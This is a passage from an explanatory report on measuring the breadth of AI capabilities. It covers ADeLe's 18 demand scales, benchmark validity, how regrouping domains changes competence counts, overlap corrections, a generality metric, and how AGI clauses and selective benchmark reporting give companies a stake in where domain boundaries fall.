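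The experiment, however, counted six scores instead of four because it split comprehension from expression and logical from quantitative reasoning. A model that passed those four parts but failed attention and abstraction would have passed four of the six parts (67%) but only two of the four domains (50%). It would therefore meet a 60% requirement if the six parts were counted, but not if the four domains were.

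### A rule for telling abilities apart

The questions and ratings in this proposal come from ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"). *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) describes the method in full. The EU study's four authors all worked on ADeLe too, so the study and ADeLe are not independent.

Zhou and colleagues count two abilities as distinct if many tasks could conceivably require a lot of one but not the other. They give the example of a well-known psychological test in which Sally puts a marble in a basket and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. Saying where Sally will look for the marble may demand level 4 in understanding other minds but level 0 in quantitative reasoning. A puzzle about which As are Bs and which Bs are Cs may demand level 4 in logic and level 0 in understanding other minds.

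Under this rule, two abilities remain distinct even if every person or model that is good at one is also good at the other. The boundaries therefore don't change when developers release new models, whereas the results of factor analysis can. But the rule depends on judgements about which tasks are conceivable, and it doesn't show that any actual system has one ability without the other. It also doesn't determine how finely to divide abilities, because someone could split logical reasoning again wherever some tasks need one part of it and not the other.

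Zhou and colleagues arrived at 18 kinds of demand:

| Group | Demands |
|---|---|
| General abilities (11) | attention; verbal comprehension; verbal expression; abstraction and learning; identifying relevant information; critical thinking; knowing what one knows; understanding other minds; logical reasoning; quantitative reasoning; spatial and physical reasoning |
| Knowledge (5) | applied sciences; formal sciences; natural sciences; social sciences and humanities; everyday life |
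| Other sources of difficulty (2) | how unusual the task is; how long it takes |

The last group accounts for questions that are hard for reasons unrelated to ability. Ten simple sums marked as a single question are harder to get right than one sum, but they don't require better arithmetic. A nineteenth measure records how hard the answer is to guess, but it isn't a rated demand.

Each demand has a scale from 0 to 5 and above, with a written description and three examples for every level. Difficulty rises roughly tenfold with each level. For example, a question is at level 3 if a random group of 1,000 people would almost always include someone who could answer it but a group of 100 might not. This should make a 3 in logic comparable with a 3 in chemistry. So far it is only a rule of thumb, because Zhou and colleagues haven't tested the levels on large numbers of people. Burden and colleagues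 estimate that confirming the highest level directly would take about 100,000 participants.

GPT-4o applied the scales to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, producing 289,944 ratings. To check these ratings, five members of the research team rated a sample of 900 questions and settled their larger disagreements by discussion. Their agreement with GPT-4o averaged 0.86 on an index where anything above 0.7 counts as good. This supports the ratings, though people outside the project might have agreed less, and some questions were beyond the raters' expertise.

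### From ratings to an ability profile

Zhou and colleagues measure a model's ability on one demand by excluding every question that requires a higher level of some other ability. They then plot the model's success rate at each level of that demand and fit a curve. The model's ability is the level at which the curve reaches 50%. For knowledge of natural science, 3,785 questions remained, and the largest LLaMA model had an ability of 4.3.

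An ability measured this way doesn't depend on how many hard questions the test includes. LLaMA answered 62% of those science questions correctly. If the test repeated the level-5 questions hundreds of times, LLaMA's overall score would fall below 40%, but its success rate at each level would stay the same, and so would its ability.

These ratings are useful for comparing four benchmarks that all supposedly test mathematical reasoning. The 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model scores 90.5% on GSM8K, 61.8% on the easy half of OlymMATH, 59.1% on GPQA and 13.3% on the hard half of OlymMATH. Someone who treated reasoning as one domain could conclude from the scores alone that the model reasons very well or very badly. According to the ratings, the hard half of OlymMATH demands much more reasoning than GSM8K, and GPQA demands less reasoning than the easy half of OlymMATH but much more knowledge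 of natural and applied science.

The profiles also give some evidence that the abilities are separate in real models. Models' knowledge depended mostly on their size. Models trained to reason at length before answering, whether small or large, were better at logic, mathematics, identifying relevant information and even understanding other minds. A developer can therefore apparently improve reasoning without adding much knowledge.

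None of the 15 models is newer than March 2025, when Zhou and colleagues posted the first version of their paper, and the best of them was OpenAI's o1. Some of o1's abilities are above 5, where the scales end, so the researchers had to extrapolate. Testing today's models would take harder questions, which Zhou and colleagues acknowledge are scarce in the current set.

### Benchmarks that don't measure what their names suggest

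Zhou and colleagues also compared what each benchmark demands with what its designers say it tests. They counted a benchmark as sensitive to an ability if its questions demand a fair amount of it (an average of at least 2) and cover a wide range of levels (a standard deviation of at least 1). They counted it as specific if it demands little of everything else (averages below 2). None of the 20 benchmarks met both criteria well, and six weren't sensitive to any of the demands.

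One of the benchmarks consists of questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools, and is meant to test analytical reasoning, logical reasoning and reading comprehension. By Zhou and colleagues' criteria, it isn't sensitive to any of the abilities they matched with those aims, but it is sensitive to everyday knowledge (average 2.9) and knowledge of the social sciences and humanities (average 2.1).

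The LSAT questions may still require logic. If nearly all of them needed logic at level 3, the benchmark would fail the sensitivity criterion because the levels would hardly vary. The questions would test whether a model can reason at level 3, but a model that failed them could be at level 1 or level 2. The finding is therefore mainly a reason not to treat the score as a measure of how well a model reasons.

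The LSAT set is also a poor test of legal knowledge. ADeLe's scheme places law in the applied sciences, and the LSAT set isn't sensitive to that category. GPT-4o's score of 81.6% on the set is therefore weak evidence that the model is competent in law.

A benchmark on medical calculations has a similar problem, because it is sensitive to attention but not to medical knowledge or quantitative reasoning. Zhou and colleagues conclude that it tests whether a model can find the right details in the information it receives. If so, it measures a skill that reading contracts or accounts also requires.

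### Predicting success on new questions

If the 18 demands capture what makes tasks different, they should help predict which questions a model will get right. For each model, Zhou and colleagues trained a statistical method on the ratings of some questions and the model's results on them, then used it to predict the results on the rest. Like Hardy and colleagues, they measured discrimination, which is how well the predictions separate right answers from wrong ones, where guessing would score 0.5.

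Averaged over the 15 models, discrimination was 0.84 on new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 on tasks left out of training, and 0.75 when a whole benchmark was left out. The last figure is the most relevant to an untested field. It is well above chance but far from reliable. A language model fine-tuned on the text of the questions did equally well on familiar tasks but worse on unfamiliar ones.

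The ADeLe Team's summary for general readers gives about 88% accuracy for models such as GPT-4o. That figure probably refers to the discrimination of 0.88 for GPT-4o on familiar tasks, which isn't the same as predicting 88% of its results correctly.

A simpler calculation in Zhou and colleagues' supplement shows how the abilities and demands fit together. For each demand $i$, it takes the model's ability $a_i$ and the question's demand $d_i$ and computes

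$$\sigma(a_i - d_i) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a_i - d_i)}}.$$

The DeepSeek model's ability in quantitative reasoning is 4.5. For a school arithmetic problem that demands level 2, the result is 0.92, and for an olympiad problem that demands level 5, it is 0.38. The calculation then averages the results for all 18 demands, along with the chance of guessing, and gives extra weight to low values. A model with all the comprehension ability a question demands but without the necessary knowledge will therefore get a low prediction. This simple version reaches a discrimination of 0.76 without any training on the model's results beyond its ability scores.

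### How many abilities are there?

The proposals divide much the same ground into anything from four to 18 parts:

| Source | Parts | Reason for the division |
|---|---|---|
| Burden and colleagues | 4 | the most relevant of a longer list |
| Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory | 10 | patterns in people's test scores |
| Tolan and colleagues | 14 | psychology, animal research and AI |
| Zhou and colleagues | 18 | tasks could require one without the other |

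Prediction doesn't settle which number is right. Zhou and colleagues repeated their experiment with fewer measures:

| Information about each question | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 18 demands and guessability | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| 11 broader measures | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| The six most useful measures | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Only unusualness, length and guessability | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.64 |

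The version with 11 measures merges all five kinds of knowledge into one, and it predicts almost as well. For these models and questions, how advanced the knowledge is seems to matter more than which field it comes from. This is some evidence against treating fields of knowledge as separate domains, although a model trained heavily on one field could be an exception. The choice of the six most useful measures also rests on one set of models. The ranking differed between DeepSeek's and OpenAI's models, so a short list that works now may leave out a measure that becomes important later.

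The three measures in the last row have nothing to do with any particular ability, yet they predict a good deal of models' success on the benchmarks. Part of what looks like competence in a field may therefore come from familiar questions, short tasks and answers that are easy to guess.

### Ability profiles in the workplace

In an August 2026 report, *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues applied the idea to jobs. They profiled six AI systems on 18 capabilities, different from ADeLe's 18. The capabilities fall into four groups: memory, control of attention and goals, understanding objects and space, and social and communication skills. They then asked 410 employees in six occupational domains how important each capability was for their work.

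The employees' activities required much the same core of capabilities. This is weak evidence that the six occupational domains are less separate than their names imply, which the small raw distances between O\*NET's job profiles also suggested. Prunty and colleagues deliberately chose capabilities that matter for work in general and left out the specialist skills that distinguish one worker from another. A study that leaves out knowledge of law and accounting is likely to find that lawyers and accountants need similar capabilities.

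Scores also varied more across capabilities than across model families, so different developers' AI systems tended to share strengths and weaknesses. If current systems share a weakness that matters in some profession, switching to another developer's model may not help.

Prunty and colleagues combine the two profiles into a score for how suitable a system is for a task. The employees rated how important each ability is, not how much of it the task requires, so a high score doesn't show that the system is good enough. If memory and social skill matter equally in a job, a simple weighted average gives the same score to a system with levels of 5 and 1 as to one with 3 and 3, even if a social skill level of 1 is too low for the job. They recommend using the scores to decide where to run a trial, but not to replace the trial.

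### Abilities or professions as units?

Counting breadth by abilities rather than professions has two main advantages. Abilities are defined to overlap less, whereas one task can easily belong to both software and finance. They also help estimate how a model would do at work nobody has tested, because anyone who can rate the work's demands can compare them with the model's ability profile. A high score in law doesn't provide a way to make that estimate for veterinary medicine.

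Some of the abilities in ADeLe overlap. Across its questions, abstraction correlates above 0.8 with logical reasoning and with critical thinking and self-knowledge, so when a model fails a question that demands one of these abilities, the same question often demands another.

The evidence that abilities predict better is also incomplete. On familiar tasks, Zhou and colleagues' 18 demands predicted performance clearly better than six task types, such as summarising and retrieving information, or a single rating of overall difficulty. For GPT-4o, discrimination was 0.88 with the demands, 0.77 with the difficulty rating and 0.67 with the task types. But neither alternative divided the questions by profession, so the comparison doesn't show that abilities would predict better than professions would. The difficulty rating also beat the task types, which suggests that much of the demands' advantage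 over task types comes from measuring difficulty.

The case for treating professions as domains is that they match what people want to know. A law firm wants to know whether a system can review its contracts, and it can't tell that from a score of 4.3 in logical reasoning. A test made of real legal tasks can also include habits and standards that nobody thought to list as abilities. Zhou and colleagues excluded tasks with long answers or several valid ones from ADeLe so that a program could grade the results, which would rule out most contracts, research reports and investment recommendations.

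ADeLe's categories of knowledge are also too broad for the firm's purposes. *ADeLe v1.0*, the project's website from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, groups medicine, law, education, business, agriculture and most engineering under applied sciences. A model that knew a great deal of medicine and no law could get a respectable score in that category. Another category combines computer science with mathematics, and a third combines physics, chemistry and biology. These categories would separate programming from chemistry, but not legal expertise from banking expertise.

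Professions therefore seem better for stating a coverage claim, and abilities for checking whether the listed professions really differ. A developer could test a system on programming and legal work, then rate the abilities both sets of tasks require on the same scales. Passing the legal tasks would add little to the claim unless they required something the programming tasks did not, such as a high level of legal knowledge or an understanding of what the other side wants.

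## How can the choice of domain boundaries change the claim?

The same test results can make a system look competent in every domain on a list or in only half of them, depending on how they are grouped. Developers, critics and business partners may each benefit from a particular grouping. Correcting for overlap removes most of the gain from splitting a field, and one measure of generality doesn't use domains at all, but both depend on other choices that people can dispute.

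### One set of results, five groupings

Suppose competence in a domain means passing at least half of its tasks, and a system passes 6 of 6 tasks in software, 2 of 3 in research and 1 of 3 in legal or financial work.

| Grouping | Tasks passed in each domain | Competent in |
|---|---|---|
| Three fields | software 6/6, research 2/3, legal or financial 1/3 | 2 of 3 |
| Software split into three | software 2/2, 2/2 and 2/2, research 2/3, legal or financial 1/3 | 4 of 5 |
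| Research merged with legal and financial work | software 6/6, everything else 3/6 | 2 of 2 |
| Legal and financial work left out | software 6/6, research 2/3 | 2 of 2 |
| Software merged with research | technical work 8/9, legal or financial 1/3 | 1 of 2 |

Splitting software into several domains adds two successes to the count, although the system has done nothing new. Merging research with legal and financial work hides the weak field, because the merged domain's three passes out of six just meet the 50% bar. If the bar were 60%, merging would lower the result instead, because the merged domain would fail and the system would be competent in 1 of 2 domains rather than 2 of 3.

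If the 12 tasks could be grouped in any way, the scores could vary much more. Pairing each of the three failed tasks with a passed one, and treating the other six as separate domains, gives 9 of 9. Putting all nine passed tasks into one domain and leaving each failed task on its own gives 1 of 4. Few people would accept either grouping, but every grouping in the table has a label that sounds reasonable.

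Under some definitions, the domain count determines how general a system is. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a scale by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel in which a system reaches the fourth of five degrees of generality if it can operate across the majority of human cognitive task domains. If these 12 tasks represented all such work, the system would reach that degree by covering 2 of 3 domains but not by covering 1 of 2.

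### The same problem on a map

Geographers call their version of this the modifiable areal unit problem. Statistics about areas change when the borders move, even though the people stay where they are. For example, if a city has four neighbourhoods of equal size with unemployment rates of 4%, 2%, 8% and 16%, one in four has a rate above 10%. If the city merges the first with the second and the third with the fourth, the new districts have rates of 3% and 12%, so half are above 10%. If it instead merges the first with the third and the second with the fourth, the rates are 6% and 9%, and no district is above 10%. The rate for the whole city is 7.5% in every case.

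Merging geographic areas also changes correlations. It averages out local differences, so the correlation between income and education, for example, usually rises as the areas get larger. Correlations can rise in the same way when researchers average several benchmarks into one domain score.

AI tasks are easier to regroup into domains than neighbourhoods are to regroup into electoral districts. A district usually has to be one connected piece of land, but there is no agreed way to decide which tasks are adjacent.

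### Cases in AI

A clear case of splitting comes from DeepMind's *A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022), which describes Gato, a single model that could play video games, caption images, chat and stack blocks with a robot arm. DeepMind trained it on "604 distinct tasks", of which 596 were control tasks, such as games and simulated robots. Of those 596, 254 came from a single 3D environment called DM Lab, and another 110 came from four versions of one suite of movement tasks.

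Gato reached at least half of a specialist's score on over 450 of the 604 tasks, or about 75%. The specialist was typically an AI system trained for that task, and a score of zero meant acting at random. If all 254 DM Lab tasks were among the successes, the share of successes among the other 350 tasks could be as low as 56%.

The count of 604 also involves merging. The eight tasks that aren't control tasks seem to be eight collections of text and images. One of them, MassiveText, contains web pages, books, news articles and code, so all of these count as one task, while a single 3D environment counts as 254. Reed and colleagues published the breakdown, so anyone can recount, and they called these units tasks rather than domains. More recently, GDPval merged 44 occupations into a single score, which could be high even if a model did badly in several of them.

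Choosing the list of domains after seeing the results can matter more than splitting or merging them. Suppose a system has an even chance of being competent in each of ten unrelated fields. If its developer names three fields before testing, the chance that the system is competent in all three is 12.5%. If the developer instead tests all ten and names three afterward, the chance of finding at least three in which the system is competent is about 95%.

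*The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) ranked 55 models on different selections of the eight language tasks in the SuperGLUE benchmark, and the top five varied greatly. However, models that did badly on every task had almost no chance of reaching any top five, so a careful choice of tasks is very unlikely to put a generally weak system near the top.

Meta's Llama 4 is a documented case of choosing after the fact, though Meta chose among models rather than domains. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, as saying that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team used different models for different benchmarks. A list of results compiled this way doesn't describe any one system.

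Leaving out weak fields is harder to document, because outsiders seldom see the results that a developer didn't publish. According to *GardenBench* (2026), the way developers present new models lets them publish the benchmarks that went well and omit the others. But a missing score doesn't prove that the model did badly. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found that OpenAI and Anthropic gave no scores for GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 on MMLU or MATH-500, the tests on which Indian models do best. The companies may have left these tests out because leading models score so close to full marks that the results would be uninformative, but cost or marketing could also explain the omission.

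Some evidence suggests that selective reporting has a small effect overall. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimated models' capabilities from benchmarks that at least one of eight leading developers had reported, and again from benchmarks that none of them had. The difference was not statistically significant. But the comparison counts a benchmark as reported if any of the developers has published a score on it, so it could miss a developer that leaves out its own bad result on a test its rivals report.

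Sceptics can also redraw boundaries, by merging the fields where a system does well ("it's all just text"), splitting the ones where it does badly, or adding a requirement each time the system meets the old ones. Toby Walsh's bet that GPT-6 Astra fails at something trivial for an eight-year-old is similarly flexible, because it leaves the task unspecified until someone finds a failure.

A requirement that excludes current AI systems wasn't necessarily chosen for that purpose. Steve Wozniak, a founder of Apple, proposed that a machine should have to enter an ordinary American home and make coffee, which rules out every model without a body. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) dates the proposal to 2010, so Wozniak can't have designed it to exclude today's language models.

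### Correcting for overlap

One way to make splitting less profitable is to give less credit for domains that are closely correlated. Suppose scores in $k$ domains all vary equally across AI systems, with variance $\sigma^2$, and that the average correlation between domains is $r$. The variance of a system's average score is then

$$\frac{\sigma^2\,[1+(k-1)r]}{k}.$$

If there were $n$ unrelated domains, the variance would be $\sigma^2/n$. Setting the two equal gives the number of unrelated domains that would be worth as much as the actual list:

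$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)r}.$$

Three domains count as three if they are uncorrelated, but as one if they are perfectly correlated. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. At that correlation, three domains count as 3/(1 + 2 × 0.68), or about 1.3. Ten count as about 1.4, and no number of domains could count as more than 1/0.68, or about 1.47.

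The correction removes nearly all the benefit of splitting software into three domains. The new domains would probably correlate more closely with one another than with the rest. If the correlation among them is 0.79, Epoch's figure for benchmarks in the same category, the average correlation among all five domains is 0.71. The plain count then rises from three to five, but the effective number rises only from 1.27 to 1.30.

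The formula assumes that every domain has equal weight and that scores vary by the same amount in each. It also treats the correlation as a fixed property of the domains, but the correlation depends on which systems are in the sample. Three domains count as 1.5 if $r$ is 0.48, the figure Zhu reported for one leaderboard after adjusting for model size. They count as 1.1 if $r$ is 0.92, the median correlation between exam subjects in Xie and colleagues' data.

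A correlation between software and science scores can hide large differences among developers. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.72 between SWE-bench, a software test, and GPQA Diamond, a science test, across 34 models from ten laboratories. But the slope was 1.15 for Google's models and 0.23 for DeepSeek's, so a given gain on one test came with a much larger gain on the other at Google than at DeepSeek.

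The 0.68 may not suit professions at all, because Epoch's categories left out law and finance. It is also a correlation between single benchmarks. A domain score that averages several benchmarks is less noisy, as with merged neighbourhoods, so it correlates more strongly with other domain scores. If each domain score averaged five benchmarks with Epoch's correlations, the correlation between domains would be

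$$\frac{0.68}{(1 + 4 \times 0.79)/5} = 0.82,$$

and three domains would count as 1.1. On the other hand, a few developers that trained heavily on legal work could lower the correlation between law and everything else.

An effective number of 1.3 describes how much the list adds to a comparison between systems, not how much work the three fields contain. A customer who needs both programs and contracts still gets two useful things from a model that can write both, even if every model that is good at one is good at the other.

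### A measure that needs no domains

Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, tried to avoid the problem by measuring generality without dividing tasks into domains. In their opening example, two agents each answer 62.5% of 24 questions correctly. When the questions are grouped into six tasks, the first agent gets something right in every task and the second fails two tasks completely, so the first looks more general. When the same questions are regrouped into four domains, the first agent fails every question in one of them. The second agent reliably answers easy questions and does worse on harder ones.

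They therefore call an agent general if it can do everything up to some level of difficulty, whatever the subject. Let $\psi(h)$ be the share of tasks of difficulty $h$ that an agent gets right. Its capability $\Psi$, its spread $S$ and its generality $\Gamma$ are

$$\Psi = \int_0^\infty \psi(h)\,dh, \qquad S = \sqrt{2\int_0^\infty h\,\psi(h)\,dh - \Psi^2}, \qquad \Gamma = \frac{1}{S}.$$

Capability is the area under the curve of success against difficulty. Spread is zero if the agent solves everything up to a certain difficulty and nothing beyond it, and it grows as the agent fails easier tasks while solving harder ones. Three invented systems with the same capability show the difference:

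| Tasks solved | Capability | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| all up to difficulty 5, none above | 5 | 0 | infinite |
| all up to 4, half from 4 to 6, none above | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| half at every difficulty up to 10, none above | 5 | 5 | 0.2 |

Separating generality from capability was informative in real tests. On one set of letter puzzles, a computer program had higher capability than one human subject but lower generality. In a maze test with 496 people, no single factor explained more than 12.3% of the variance, yet some individuals were very general. A factor for the whole group can't show how general an individual is.

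The measure's main weakness is that it needs a scale of difficulty that means the same thing in every field. Someone has to decide whether a hard contract is as difficult as a hard program, and that decision can favour one system over another, much as the choice of domain boundaries can. ADeLe's demand levels are an attempt at such a scale, but they are still largely untested. Evaluators can instead measure difficulty by how often other agents fail, but then the result depends on which agents are in the group.

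The mix of tasks matters as well. Suppose a system solves every software task up to difficulty 5, none above that, and no legal tasks at all. Its generality is infinite if there are no legal tasks in the set, 2.0 if 1% of the tasks at each difficulty level are legal, and 0.4 if half are. Nobody has to label the tasks by domain to calculate this measure, but whoever assembles them still decides how much weight legal tasks get.

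A system that solves every trivial task and nothing else has infinite generality, so a generality figure is useful only alongside a measure of capability.

### Who gains from which boundary

A developer looking for customers benefits from listing many separate fields with a good score in each. The same developer might prefer a shorter list when talking to European regulators, because the EU's AI Act places duties on the makers of models that can do a wide range of distinct tasks. A company that sells specialised legal software, by contrast, gains if law firms believe that competence in other fields is weak evidence of competence in law.

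Until recently, a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft gave both companies a financial interest in the definition of AGI. The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026) describes an "AGI clause" that could have cut Microsoft off from OpenAI's technology once OpenAI built a "highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". "Most" could mean most tasks, most occupations or most wages, and a system might meet the definition by one of these measures but not another.

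Under the terms that Microsoft (2025) announced that October, an independent panel of experts would have had to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. OpenAI was to share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would have ended then or in 2030, whichever came first, though it kept its rights to models and products through 2032. OpenAI therefore had a reason to favour a lenient count of domains, and Microsoft a strict one.

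The companies removed this dependence in April 2026. Under the new terms, OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a cap, and Microsoft keeps a licence through 2032 that is no longer exclusive (OpenAI, 2026). A person familiar with Microsoft's position told The Irish Times that the company had given up exclusivity in return for certainty. Both companies evidently preferred fixed dates to a future argument over whether AGI had arrived.

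A deal between OpenAI and Amazon may have had a similar condition. In February 2026, Reuters' *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* relayed a report that $35 billion of the money might depend on a stock market listing or an AGI milestone, but Reuters could not verify the report. In its filing, Amazon mentioned a listing or "specified milestones" and kept the right to invest sooner. By the end of July it had invested the full amount, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI had not gone public, and Amazon did not explain why it had paid, so the payment is not evidence that anyone decided OpenAI had reached AGI.

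### Facts and values

These disputes may never have a purely factual answer. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that definitions of AGI always depend on assumptions about what is valuable. They describe "intelligence" as a thick concept, the philosophical term for a concept that both describes and evaluates. Calling someone healthy, for example, describes their body and also implies that its condition is good.

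OpenAI's definition counts economically valuable work and so treats other work as less important. Caring for a relative at home takes skill, but nobody pays for it, so a system could meet the definition without being any help with it. Whether to include physical tasks also depends partly on what people want machines to do. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues don't consider these choices mistakes, but they object that people often present them as technical matters and leave them to a few companies.

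The usual reply is that a definition can be a shared standard for comparing systems, with no claim that it captures what intelligence really is. "Levels of AGI" begins this way, aiming to give researchers a common language. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues answer that the paper doesn't stay neutral, because Morris and colleagues also want the tests to include things people value beyond economic output, even where these are harder to measure.

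It is probably impossible to choose a list of fields without deciding what matters, but some parts of a breadth claim are still factual. Statisticians have to decide which goods belong in a price index, but once they have, whether prices rose is a question of fact. Similarly, values help determine whether law belongs on the list and how much weight it has, but experiments can show whether a system passes the legal tasks and whether training it on programs improves its results on them.

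### Safeguards and their costs

Developers can't choose domains to suit their results if the list of domains, the grouping of tasks and the definition of a pass are all fixed before testing. The Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of language models, came close to this by testing every model on the same six benchmarks. Kearns describes how it also made each result public and permanent to discourage selective reporting. It covered 4,576 models before its organisers closed it, partly because the benchmarks didn't test the reasoning and agentic abilities of newer models. A fixed list goes out of date, and developers can train models for it while it is in use.

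Another safeguard is to have outsiders choose the list. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) collected the benchmarks in release reports from five developers and kept those that at least two developers had used. This rule is hard for any one developer to manipulate, but it leaves out any field that all five ignore. Developers may also copy benchmarks from each other's reports to make comparison easier, so two developers that use the same benchmark haven't always chosen it independently.

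Outsiders can have interests of their own. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark, and then used it to advertise its o3 model. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions, and the mathematicians who contributed problems didn't know about OpenAI's role until the day it announced o3's results. *The Benchmark Trap* adds that only a verbal agreement prevented OpenAI from training on the benchmark. Disclosing who paid for a benchmark and who saw the questions takes little effort. Independent testing is harder to arrange, because someone other than the developer has to pay for it and the developer has to give the testers access.

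Reporting results under several partitions would show how much a claim depends on the boundaries. For example, the system with 12 tasks passed nine and was competent in anywhere from half to all of the domains, depending on the grouping. It was weak in legal and financial work whenever that counted as a separate domain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* does something similar by repeating its analysis 100 times with randomly chosen benchmarks removed.

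*Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter* (2026) found that researchers who test models on only part of a benchmark rarely justify their selection by checking whether it preserves the overall ranking. The paper offers a procedure for this check, which estimates uncertainty by resampling. The procedure is meant for collections of more than 50 tasks, so it would be of little use for a short list of professions.

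A result reported under several partitions no longer fits in a headline, and readers can still quote only the partition they like. Developers could instead publish whether the system passed or failed each task and let others group the tasks. Readers would need to know what each task involved to group it sensibly, but publishing the tasks in full would let other developers train on them. A short description of each task would reduce this risk, though readers would have to trust that the descriptions were accurate.
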